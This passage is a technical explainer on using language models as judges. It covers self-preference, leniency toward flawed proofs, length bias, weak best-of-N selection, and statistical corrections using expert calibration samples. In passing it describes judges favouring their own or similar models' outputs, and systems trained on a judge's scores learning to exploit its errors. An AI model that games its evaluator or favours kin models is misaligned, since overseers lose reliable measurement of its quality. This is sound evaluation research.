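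Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied newer models with a different method. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. Ansari and colleagues compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not be counted as favouring itself just because it wrote a good answer and ranked it highly.

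All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average (inferred from its win rate against its competitors), where 1 is the top, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. A company that used Sol as its only judge would conclude that Sol was one of the best models in the group, but the other seven judges would place it in the middle.

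Hiding the models' names made little difference to self-preference, which fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on a subset of questions. The models were apparently responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style or a preferred kind of evidence. Removing the grading criteria didn't help either.

Scores and rankings can also suggest opposite conclusions about whether a judge favors its own answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge that scores everyone harshly can give its own answers lower scores than other judges do and still favor them, so a check for self-preference has to account for each judge's general strictness.

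The two studies differ on how commonly models favour themselves. They used different models and tasks, and neither compared the judges' verdicts with expert grades of the same answers. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven may sometimes have been right. A developer therefore can't assume the size or even the direction of the effect for a particular judge.

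To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues also asked judges to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. In four models that strongly favoured their own answers, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

### Length, style and plausible mistakes

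A judge may also reward features that make an output look good. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another to the same question tended to rank 1.31 places higher with the same judge, after adjusting for which model wrote it. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete and completeness was one of the criteria. But if the judge rewards length more than experts would, it will overrate systems that write long answers.

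Mathematical proofs are a better test, because experts can establish whether the reasoning is valid. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five AI models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1, and seven language models graded the same proofs.

Experts gave the proofs an average score of 0.795. The closest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, averaged 0.830, and the most lenient, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 0.901. If a score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass, experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and Llama passed 90.2%. Llama also passed about three-quarters of the proofs that experts failed, and even GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of them.

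The bias formula also explains how DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', at 72.2%, despite making more errors than GPT-5.2 Pro. DeepSeek wrongly failed 12.3% of the good proofs, which lowered its pass rate by 8.3 points, and wrongly passed 39.6% of the bad ones, which raised it by 12.8 points, leaving a bias of about 4.5 points. GPT-5.2 Pro had a larger bias, 6.4 points, but misjudged only about 18% of the proofs, compared with DeepSeek's 21%. A developer who chose between them by how closely their pass rates matched the experts' would have picked the less accurate judge.

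The direction of the errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 below the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that omit routine steps, while the judges deduct points for the omissions. If one system is stronger in combinatorics and another in complex analysis, the same judge can score the first too high and the second too low.

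Appearance seems to contribute to the leniency. Llama and Qwen gave higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The correlations were weak, at about 0.16, and don't control for proof quality. Self-preference had almost no effect. After adjusting for the experts' grades and each judge's strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judging a model from the same family changed the score by between −0.014 and +0.033. This is the best evidence here that self-preference can be small, because it uses expert grades. However, self-preference may affect proofs graded against a detailed rubric less than it affects medical advice.

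### Human and machine writing

A judge's error rates can also depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 answers from high-school students to 14 exam problems and had language models write another 224 for the same problems. Human experts graded both sets in the same way, and four judges then graded them using the experts' rubrics.

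| Judge | Exact match, machine solutions | Exact match, student solutions | Off by two or more points, machine | Off by two or more points, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work. A second human marker gave the same mark as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers and was never off by two points, so unclear marking rules don't explain the gap. Mao and colleagues attribute it to the students' more varied reasoning. The students' next steps were also harder for a separate language model to predict than the machines'. The student answers were handwritten and went through text recognition and correction before reaching the judges, which may also have contributed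 to the gap.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more. In 26 of them, Gemini mainly misjudged the severity of an error, often by giving partial credit that the student hadn't earned. In another 20, it was usually too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

A comparison between an AI system and people requires measuring the judge's accuracy on both. Suppose the contract company measures its judge's accuracy on the assistant's summaries and then uses the judge to compare the assistant with junior lawyers. The measured error rates apply only to the assistant's summaries, so experts need to grade the lawyers' summaries too.

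### Systems of similar ability

Developers often validate a judge by checking whether it ranks a wide range of systems in the same order as people do. This test is easy if some of the systems are much better than others. The harder task in practice is comparing a new version with the last one.

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested eight automatic evaluations against Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers from two unnamed models. One was the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each system's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. Over all systems, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.869 with the human ranking, which means that, leaving ties aside, the two rankings ordered about 93% of pairs the same way. For pairs whose AlpacaEval scores were less than two points apart, the correlation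 was 0.196, or agreement on about 60% of pairs, which is not much better than chance.

Two points is also about the improvement that recent papers typically report on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.517 for pairs less than five points apart and 0.730 for pairs less than ten points apart. For the other evaluations where Xu and colleagues had enough close pairs, correlations were also low at the margins that papers usually report, between −0.14 and 0.38.

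Judge bias is only one possible cause. With 805 prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by a point or two, and the human ranking of two similar models is also uncertain. Whether bias or chance produced a developer's two-point gain, a high correlation across all systems is not evidence that the gain is real. The data come from a May 2024 leaderboard, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges and systems.

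### Choosing one output from several

Some developers use a judge to choose between outputs as well as to measure a system. The contract company could generate four summaries of each contract and send the customer the one with the highest score. The judge would then have to recognise the best of the four, and a high correlation with quality over the whole data set doesn't show that it can.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, with four answers per prompt. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data, which are themselves only an approximation of quality. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that always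 choosing the best answer would have given. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and both sets of scores reflect this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Knowing that one contract is harder to summarise than another doesn't help the company choose between four summaries of the same contract.

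Ties made the choice even harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Landesberg gives an example in which four answers have true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the company has to choose at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74 instead of 0.90.

The judge gave ties much less often when it compared two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, some of them easy, the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for the computing used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

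Landesberg tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and all five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2 did best, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, and achieved 69% of the possible gain. Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with a correlation of 0.23 and 19% of the gain.

A weak judge can look accurate when some test items are easy to grade. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the original four answers apart. A company that tests its judge on a mix of good summaries and obviously broken ones will get a similarly inflated result.

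### Selecting for the judge's errors

Selecting outputs by the judge's score changes the mix of outputs, and so changes the judge's bias. Suppose the company has its assistant redraft each summary until the judge passes one, with each draft independent of the last. The judge passes 630 good drafts and 60 bad ones out of every 1,000, so 91.3% of the delivered summaries are good, up from 70% without selection. But the judge has passed every delivered summary, so its score for them is 100%, and its bias has gone from −1 point to +8.7 points.

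The remaining bad summaries are the ones the judge mistook for good. Running the same judge again wouldn't find them if it repeats its verdicts. The agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would be 91.3% on the delivered summaries, higher than the original 87%, even though the judge would catch none of the bad ones.

The same thing happens with numerical scores. An output can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and the highest of several scores usually reflects both. Suppose quality and scores both follow bell curves, with the within-prompt correlation of 0.27 that Landesberg found. The highest-scoring of four answers would then be about 1.03 standard deviations above average in score but only 0.28 above average in quality. The rest of its apparent lead would be error. Picking the highest-scoring answer would achieve 27% of the possible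 gain in quality, somewhat more than the 21% that Landesberg observed.

Training on a judge's scores applies this pressure many times. In each round, the system becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well, whatever the reason for the score. If the judge overrates confident summaries, the system will learn to sound confident. Choosing among four drafts can only select errors the assistant already makes, but training can make those errors more common. Landesberg tested a single round of selection with a fixed judge, not training, and infers the consequences for training from the same mechanism.

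Systems A and B could be the same assistant before and after such training. The judge's score would then rise by 3.9 points while the share of summaries that experts would pass fell by four points. A company that used this judge to evaluate the change would release the worse version.

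## Correcting the judge's score with a sample of expert grades

If lawyers grade some of the same summaries as the judge, the company can measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Suppose the judge has graded 10,000 summaries by the original assistant and passed about 69% of them. Lawyers have also graded 400 of these, which the company picked at random. The 400 are a calibration sample, a set of items that both the judge and an expert have graded.

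The simplest option is to ignore the judge and report the lawyers' pass rate. With a true rate of 70%, 400 grades give a 95% margin of error of about ±4.5 points (1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 400)). A correction is worthwhile if it uses the judge's grades to shrink that margin without bringing back the judge's bias.

### Inverting the error rates

The judge's pass rate, g, combines the good summaries it passes with the bad ones it passes by mistake. As before, b is the share that experts would pass, p is the judge's sensitivity and q is its specificity:

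g = pb + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Solving for b gives the correction:

b = (g + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For the original assistant, the corrected score is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70, or 70%. For System B, the rival whose polished summaries the judge overrated, it is (0.729 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 66%. The correction restores the right order of the two systems.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But the company doesn't know p and q and has to estimate them from the calibration sample. Suppose the 400 summaries happen to include slightly too many good ones, so that lawyers pass 288 of them (72%). The judge passes 262 of those 288 and 26 of the other 112, so the estimated sensitivity is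 0.910 and the specificity 0.768. If the judge passed 69% of the remaining 9,600 summaries, the formula gives 67.6%, which is 2.4 points too low.

An honest margin of error has to include this uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues use the following approximate variance:

variance = [g(1 − g)/N + b²p(1 − p)/m₁ + (1 − b)²q(1 − q)/m₀] / (p + q − 1)²

N is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration sample. The term with N covers chance variation in the judge's pass rate. The terms with m₁ and m₀ cover chance variation in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and they make up about 93% of the total here. Dividing by 0.70² then roughly doubles that total. The margin is ±4.8 points, wider than the ±4.5 from the lawyers' grades alone. Even an unlimited number of judge grades would only reduce the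 margin to ±4.7.

Inversion removes the bias, but with this judge it is less precise than using the expert grades alone. Lee and colleagues show that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, inversion does better than expert grades alone only when both are above about 85%. The threshold is higher when the true pass rate is far from one half. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

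In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration items, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended. Intervals computed as if the judge were perfect almost never did, except near the few pass rates where the judge's errors cancel out. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models contained the human win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

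### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference adjusts the judge's score without using its error rates. It takes the judge's average grade on the outputs that experts haven't seen and adds the average expert-minus-judge difference from the calibration sample. That difference estimates the judge's bias with its sign reversed, so adding it corrects for the bias. In the sample above, the judge and the lawyers each passed 288 of the 400 summaries, so the difference is zero and the estimate is the judge's average on the other summaries, 69%.

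The same calculation can be written in another way:

estimate = expert rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

In the basic version, the weight w is 1. The judge passed 72% of the sample but only 69% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average, so the formula lowers the lawyers' 72%. But part of that three-point gap is the judge's own noise. It is better to adjust for only some of it, and Dorner and colleagues give the weight that minimizes the variance:

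w = covariance of judge and expert grades / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge grades]

Here n is the number of expert grades. For the contract judge, w is 0.66, and the estimate is 72 − 0.66 × 3, or 70.0%. The estimate matches the true rate by luck, but the smaller margin of error is a result of the method.

Inversion is the same formula with a different weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives that weight as 1 / (p + q − 1), which is about 1.4 for this judge. Inversion therefore adjusts the experts' figure by about 1.4 times the gap, while the most precise estimate would adjust it by two-thirds of the gap.

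| Method | Weight | Estimate in this sample | Margin of error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 0 | 72.0% | ±4.5 points | 400 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.66 | 70.0% | ±3.3 points | about 740 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 1 | 69.0% | ±3.7 points | about 600 |
| Inversion | about 1.4 | 67.6% | ±4.8 points | about 340 |

The effective sample size is the number of independent expert grades that would give the same precision. With the best weight, the company's 400 expert grades have an effective sample size of about 740. In practice, the company has to estimate the weight from the same 400 grades, which reduces precision little at this size but can reduce it noticeably with a few dozen.

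### Calibration samples that aren't random

Inversion can be the better choice, despite its lower precision, when the calibration set has a larger share of bad outputs than real use does. Companies often add bad outputs to the set to study the judge's mistakes. Suppose half of the 400 summaries are bad, compared with 30% of the assistant's real output. The lawyers then pass 50% of the sample and the judge passes 55%. Prediction-powered inference estimates a pass rate of 64% with full weight and about 60% with the best weight. Inversion still gives the correct 70%, because adding bad summaries doesn't change the share of bad summaries that the judge catches.

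Lee and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation. They held the true rate at 50% and varied the calibration sample's rate from 25% to 75%. Inversion stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed.

That robustness requires the added bad summaries to resemble the ordinary ones. If the company picks blatant failures, the judge may catch 95% of them, and the estimated specificity will be 0.95 instead of 0.80. Inversion then gives (0.69 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 75%. If the lawyers grade only short contracts because they are quicker to read, both methods can fail, since the judge may make different errors on long ones. The best protection is to draw the calibration sample at random from the outputs the judge has graded. Even then, the correction covers only those 10,000 summaries, which may not represent the customers' contracts.

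### How much a judge can save

With the best weight, the precision depends on the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' grades, ρ². If the company had unlimited judge grades, n expert grades would give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) expert grades used alone. For pass-or-fail grades, ρ is the phi coefficient, which is 0.69 for the contract judge, so ρ² is 0.48 and 400 expert grades would be equivalent to about 770. The first 10,000 judge grades bring the figure to 740, so running the judge on another million summaries would add only about 30.

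The agreement rate is a poor guide to how much the judge reduces the number of expert grades needed. The judge agrees with experts more often on the improved assistant than on the original, but ρ² for the improved assistant is only 0.20, so 400 expert grades combined with the judge's scores are about as precise as 495 expert grades alone. A program that passed outputs at random, at the same rate as the experts, would have no bias on average and could agree with them often, but it would not reduce the number of expert grades needed.

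Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased formula can do better if it uses only a random sample of paired pass-or-fail grades plus further judge grades. They also prove that if the judge's agreement rate is no higher than the system's own pass rate, and both are at least 50%, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half.

A short version of the argument runs as follows, with a for the agreement rate and b for the pass rate:

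1. A program that passed everything would agree with the experts on a share b of the outputs, which is at least as often as the judge does. The judge therefore gains nothing overall by failing outputs. At least half of those it fails must be ones that experts would pass.
2. Split the outputs into those the judge passes and those it fails, and let c be the share of a group that experts would pass. Step 1 shows that c is at least ½ among the outputs the judge fails. It is also at least ½ among those the judge passes, because a and b are both at least ½.
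3. Within a group, the variance of the expert grades is c(1 − c). Since c is at least ½, this is at least (1 − c)/2. Averaged over the two groups, 1 − c is the overall share of bad outputs, 1 − b. So the average variance within groups is at least (1 − b)/2.
4. The total variance of the expert grades is b(1 − b). Knowing the judge's verdict therefore leaves at least 1/(2b) of the variance unexplained, and 1/(2b) is at least ½. The unexplained share equals 1 − ρ², so n / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2n.

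The limit applies to the improved assistant because the judge's agreement rate (89.5%) is below the assistant's pass rate (95%). The actual gain is much smaller than a doubling.

### Exceptions and measured savings

The limit matters most for new systems that may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when grading is much easier than the task, because the judge's agreement rate can then exceed the system's pass rate. For the original assistant, the contract judge's agreement rate is 87% and the pass rate is 70%. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε. That would be about 4.6 for the original assistant, but the judge's correlation with the lawyers allows only 1.9, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger saving.

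A judge can also report a probability instead of a pass or fail, which gives the correction more information. Dorner and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test they used for their ranking experiment. The gain was slightly above two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for a stronger model. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a similar limit when the judge reports probabilities.

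Most of the other gains they measured are also below a factor of two. These gains are the most the observed correlations would allow with unlimited judge grades, so a real project would get less. On MMLU, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some chatbots but never passed it. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering test, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. The earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues review rarely found gains above 50%. The maximum gain is only 12.5% when a system is right wherever its judge is right, a case that can reverse a whole ranking.

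All these models are old, and a better judge of today's systems may well save more expert grading. But the theorem applies to models of any age. Whenever the best system passes more often than the best judge agrees with experts, an evaluation still needs at least half as many expert grades as it would without the judge.

### Deciding which outputs experts grade

So far the company has taken its 400 expert grades as given. It could also start from the precision it wants. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the problem as a two-stage sample, in which the judge grades all N items and experts grade n of them. If n* is the number of expert grades that the company would need without a judge, then:

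1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)]

For a margin of ±3 points, the company would need about 900 expert grades without the judge. With 10,000 judge grades and ρ² of 0.48, it needs about 490. More judge grades cannot reduce that number below n*(1 − ρ²), or about 465. The company has to estimate ρ² before it starts, usually from a small pilot, and if the pilot overestimates the correlation, the final margin will be wider than planned.

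Kim's design lets experts grade some kinds of item at a higher rate than others. The estimator divides each expert correction by the item's probability of being selected. Because the company sets those probabilities, the estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts the experts' grades badly. The company can then send experts more of the items on which the judge is unreliable. Kim's example has 500 items of a kind where ρ² is 0.8 and 500 of a kind where it is 0.3. The smallest design that matches 200 expert grades uses 33 grades for the easier kind and 61 for the harder kind, 94 in total. A poor split needs 195, but a uniform rate needs only about 101 by the same formula, so the best split saves about 7% over uniform sampling. The largest such saving Kim reports is 12.9%, and the saving is about 2% when the kinds of item differ moderately.

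The company could also sort the outputs by the judge's grades before sampling, which statisticians call stratification. It could draw 276 of its 400 summaries from those the judge passed and 124 from those it failed, matching the 69:31 split. On average, lawyers would pass 91.3% of the first group and 22.6% of the second. Weighted by group size, the overall pass rate is 0.69 × 0.913 + 0.31 × 0.226, or 70%. The margin is ±3.3 points, the same as for prediction-powered inference with the best weight, because the two methods use the same information when the judge grades only pass or fail. The most efficient split, about 240 and 160, would narrow the margin only to ±3.2.

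Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how far this overlap extends to judges that give finer scores. They used three sets of human preferences between answers, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. The human grades already existed, so the researchers could hide them, reveal a quarter at a time according to each sampling plan, and compare each estimate with the full result.

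Their baseline sorted items into ten bins by automatic score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and took a weighted average of the human grades. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and nearly three times as high for some of the question-answering systems. With the bins, the best possible linear correction using the judge's scores reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, whereas a fitted correction without bins reduced it by 5% to 38% on the preference data. Comparing a new correction with plain random sampling can therefore show a gain that simple stratification would also have produced.

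Sampling some bins more heavily than others was riskier. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to predict where human grades would vary, and gave those bins more labels. This cut error by 49.5% in the best case and raised it by 71.7% in the worst. In that worst case, the judge's scores in the system's highest-scoring bin were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of the answers. Because the judge was overconfident, the rule predicted almost no variation in human grades there and cut the bin from 25 labels to five, leaving fewer expert grades to catch the judge's mistakes.

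A pilot can reveal where people disagree with the judge, but it uses up expert grades. In one of their plans, Liu and colleagues averaged the allocation learned from a pilot with the one based on the judge's confidence. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems compared with the confidence-based plan alone. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the pilot's results influenced how much weight the pilot grades received.

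Better estimates of individual systems didn't always produce better rankings either. With 250 labels per system, confidence-based allocation lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems but identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with proportional sampling within score bins and a weighted average of the human grades. This method needs no fitted weight or pilot and is hard to get wrong. The contract company could reasonably do the same.

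### Limits on the judge's error rates

Most of the remaining uncertainty in the contract example is about the judge, because the company has only about 120 bad summaries from which to estimate specificity. If the company knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the same data would give a margin of ±1.3 points instead of ±3.3, according to a formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't contradict the factor-of-two limit, which assumes that everything known about the judge comes from the calibration sample.

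A company that doesn't know the judge's exact error rates may still be able to rule out some values. Shen and colleagues estimate the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within set bounds. They calculate the bounds from the expert grades, as intervals that should contain each error rate with 75% probability. This adds a little bias to the estimate but reduces its variance. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that didn't stratify. A version with separate bounds for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, mainly when expert grades were scarce.

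Wrong bounds bias the estimate, and collecting more judge grades doesn't remove the bias. If the company fixed the specificity at 0.85 when it is really 0.80, its estimate would be about two points too high. Shen and colleagues show that such a bias persists as the data grow while the variance shrinks, so a method with wrong bounds can outperform alternatives on a small sample but do worse on a large one. Their theory covers error rates fixed at a single value, while the evidence for intervals taken from the data is experimental.

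### Error rates borrowed from another system

A company that tests ten versions of its assistant would need only one calibration sample instead of ten if it could measure the judge's error rates on one version and reuse them for the others. Inversion seems to allow this shortcut, because its formula treats sensitivity and specificity as properties of the judge.

If the company applies system A's error rates to system B, B's corrected score is (0.729 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 75.6%, compared with 70% for A. The correction widens B's lead over A from 3.9 points in the judge's raw scores to 5.6 points, although B is really four points worse. The lead grows because dividing by 0.70 amplifies the difference in the judge's bias toward the two systems along with their difference in quality.

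Fiedler found the same failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and two judges graded the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
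| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The intervals around the raw scores and around the shared correction excluded zero, so a developer would have confidently reported that the worse model was better. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence, but the intervals ran from about −64 points to +35 or more, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference correctly showed which model was better but overstated its lead, and with Mistral Large the interval did not contain the true value.

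The judges were too weak on Gemma's biology answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by J, its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the denominator in the inversion formula. A judge that guesses has a J of zero. On Gemma's answers, J was 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between systems, with confidence intervals for both. When J is low or clearly differs between systems, the right response is to make a weaker claim rather than search for the estimator with the most favorable result.

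Sharing error rates can still mislead when two systems pass this check. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet shared error rates gave Qwen a lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. In the contract example, J differs only slightly, at 0.70 for System A and 0.65 for System B, because B's higher sensitivity partly offsets its lower specificity. The company should therefore compare the two error rates separately. That requires expert grades of B's summaries, and once the company has enough of them to check the borrowed rates, it can use them to correct B's score directly.

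Prediction-powered inference is expensive because it needs expert grades of every system from the start, since the expert-minus-judge difference is specific to each system's outputs. With 400 expert grades for A and another 400 for B, the margin on the difference between the two systems is about ±4.7 points if the samples are independent, which is still too wide to establish a four-point lead. Having the same lawyers grade both systems' summaries of the same contracts would narrow the margin if the systems tend to fail on the same contracts.

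### Calibration goes out of date

A new version of the same assistant is also a new system. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models as judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models, then tested them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from two, and its choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all three judges and all three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Most judges also did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that weren't in their training data.

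These judges were fairly small models with special training, so a large general-purpose judge's error rate may change less. But here the error rate changed between the two tests when only the answers were different. If the contract judge's sensitivity and specificity both fell by five points after an update to the assistant, inversion with the old rates would give an estimate of 67% when the true score was 70%. A company that tracks its progress this way could mistake a change in the judge's accuracy for a change in the assistant.

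As Fiedler notes, the company can measure a new judge's errors on summaries that lawyers have already graded, without paying for new grades. But if the assistant changes, lawyers have to grade a fresh sample, because the old grades are for summaries it no longer writes.

### Still an estimate of the expert grade

Every method here treats the expert's verdict as the truth. If the lawyers who grade the calibration sample overlook a flaw, the correction will move the judge's score towards their mistaken grades. Collecting more expert grades would narrow the margin of error around the company's estimate but would not remove this bias.

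With a sound calibration sample, the company can estimate that experts would pass between about 67% and 73% of the 10,000 summaries. That range doesn't account for any gap between expert approval and real-world outcomes, which expert grades alone can't measure, however many the company collects.

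## Checking judges against each other and against known answers

Lawyers' grades are expensive, so the company may prefer to check its judge against other language models. It could have five models grade each summary and accept the majority verdict. Whether this helps depends mostly on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### What a panel adds

Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. If each judge's error has variance σ², the error in the average of k judges' scores has this variance:

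σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

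This formula is for average scores. For majority votes, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a related model in which some items are harder than others for every judge. For panels built by sampling one judge several times, the model predicted accuracy to within two percentage points. The table applies the model to five judges that all have the contract judge's error rates. Experts would pass 70% of System A's summaries and 66% of System B's.

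| | One judge | Five judges, independent errors | Five judges, errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on System A | 87% | 97.7% | 88.0% |
| Pass rate, System A | 69.0% | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| Pass rate, System B | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |

With a correlation of 0.6, the panel agrees with the lawyers only one point more often than a single judge does. It doesn't correct the ranking either, because all five judges are equally lenient towards System B. B still leads by 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 under a single judge. Even with five independent votes, B would stay slightly ahead.

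Averaging judges' scores reduces errors that differ from judge to judge but keeps the ones they share. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) works out an extreme case with twelve judges whose lasting biases correlate at 0.9. The panel reduces bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, but random variation in its scores falls to 29% of a single judge's. Its scores would therefore look very consistent while being almost as biased as a single judge's.

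### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard of 349 models, with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

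In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They also had nine models judge free-text answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy, so a judge from another company isn't necessarily independent.

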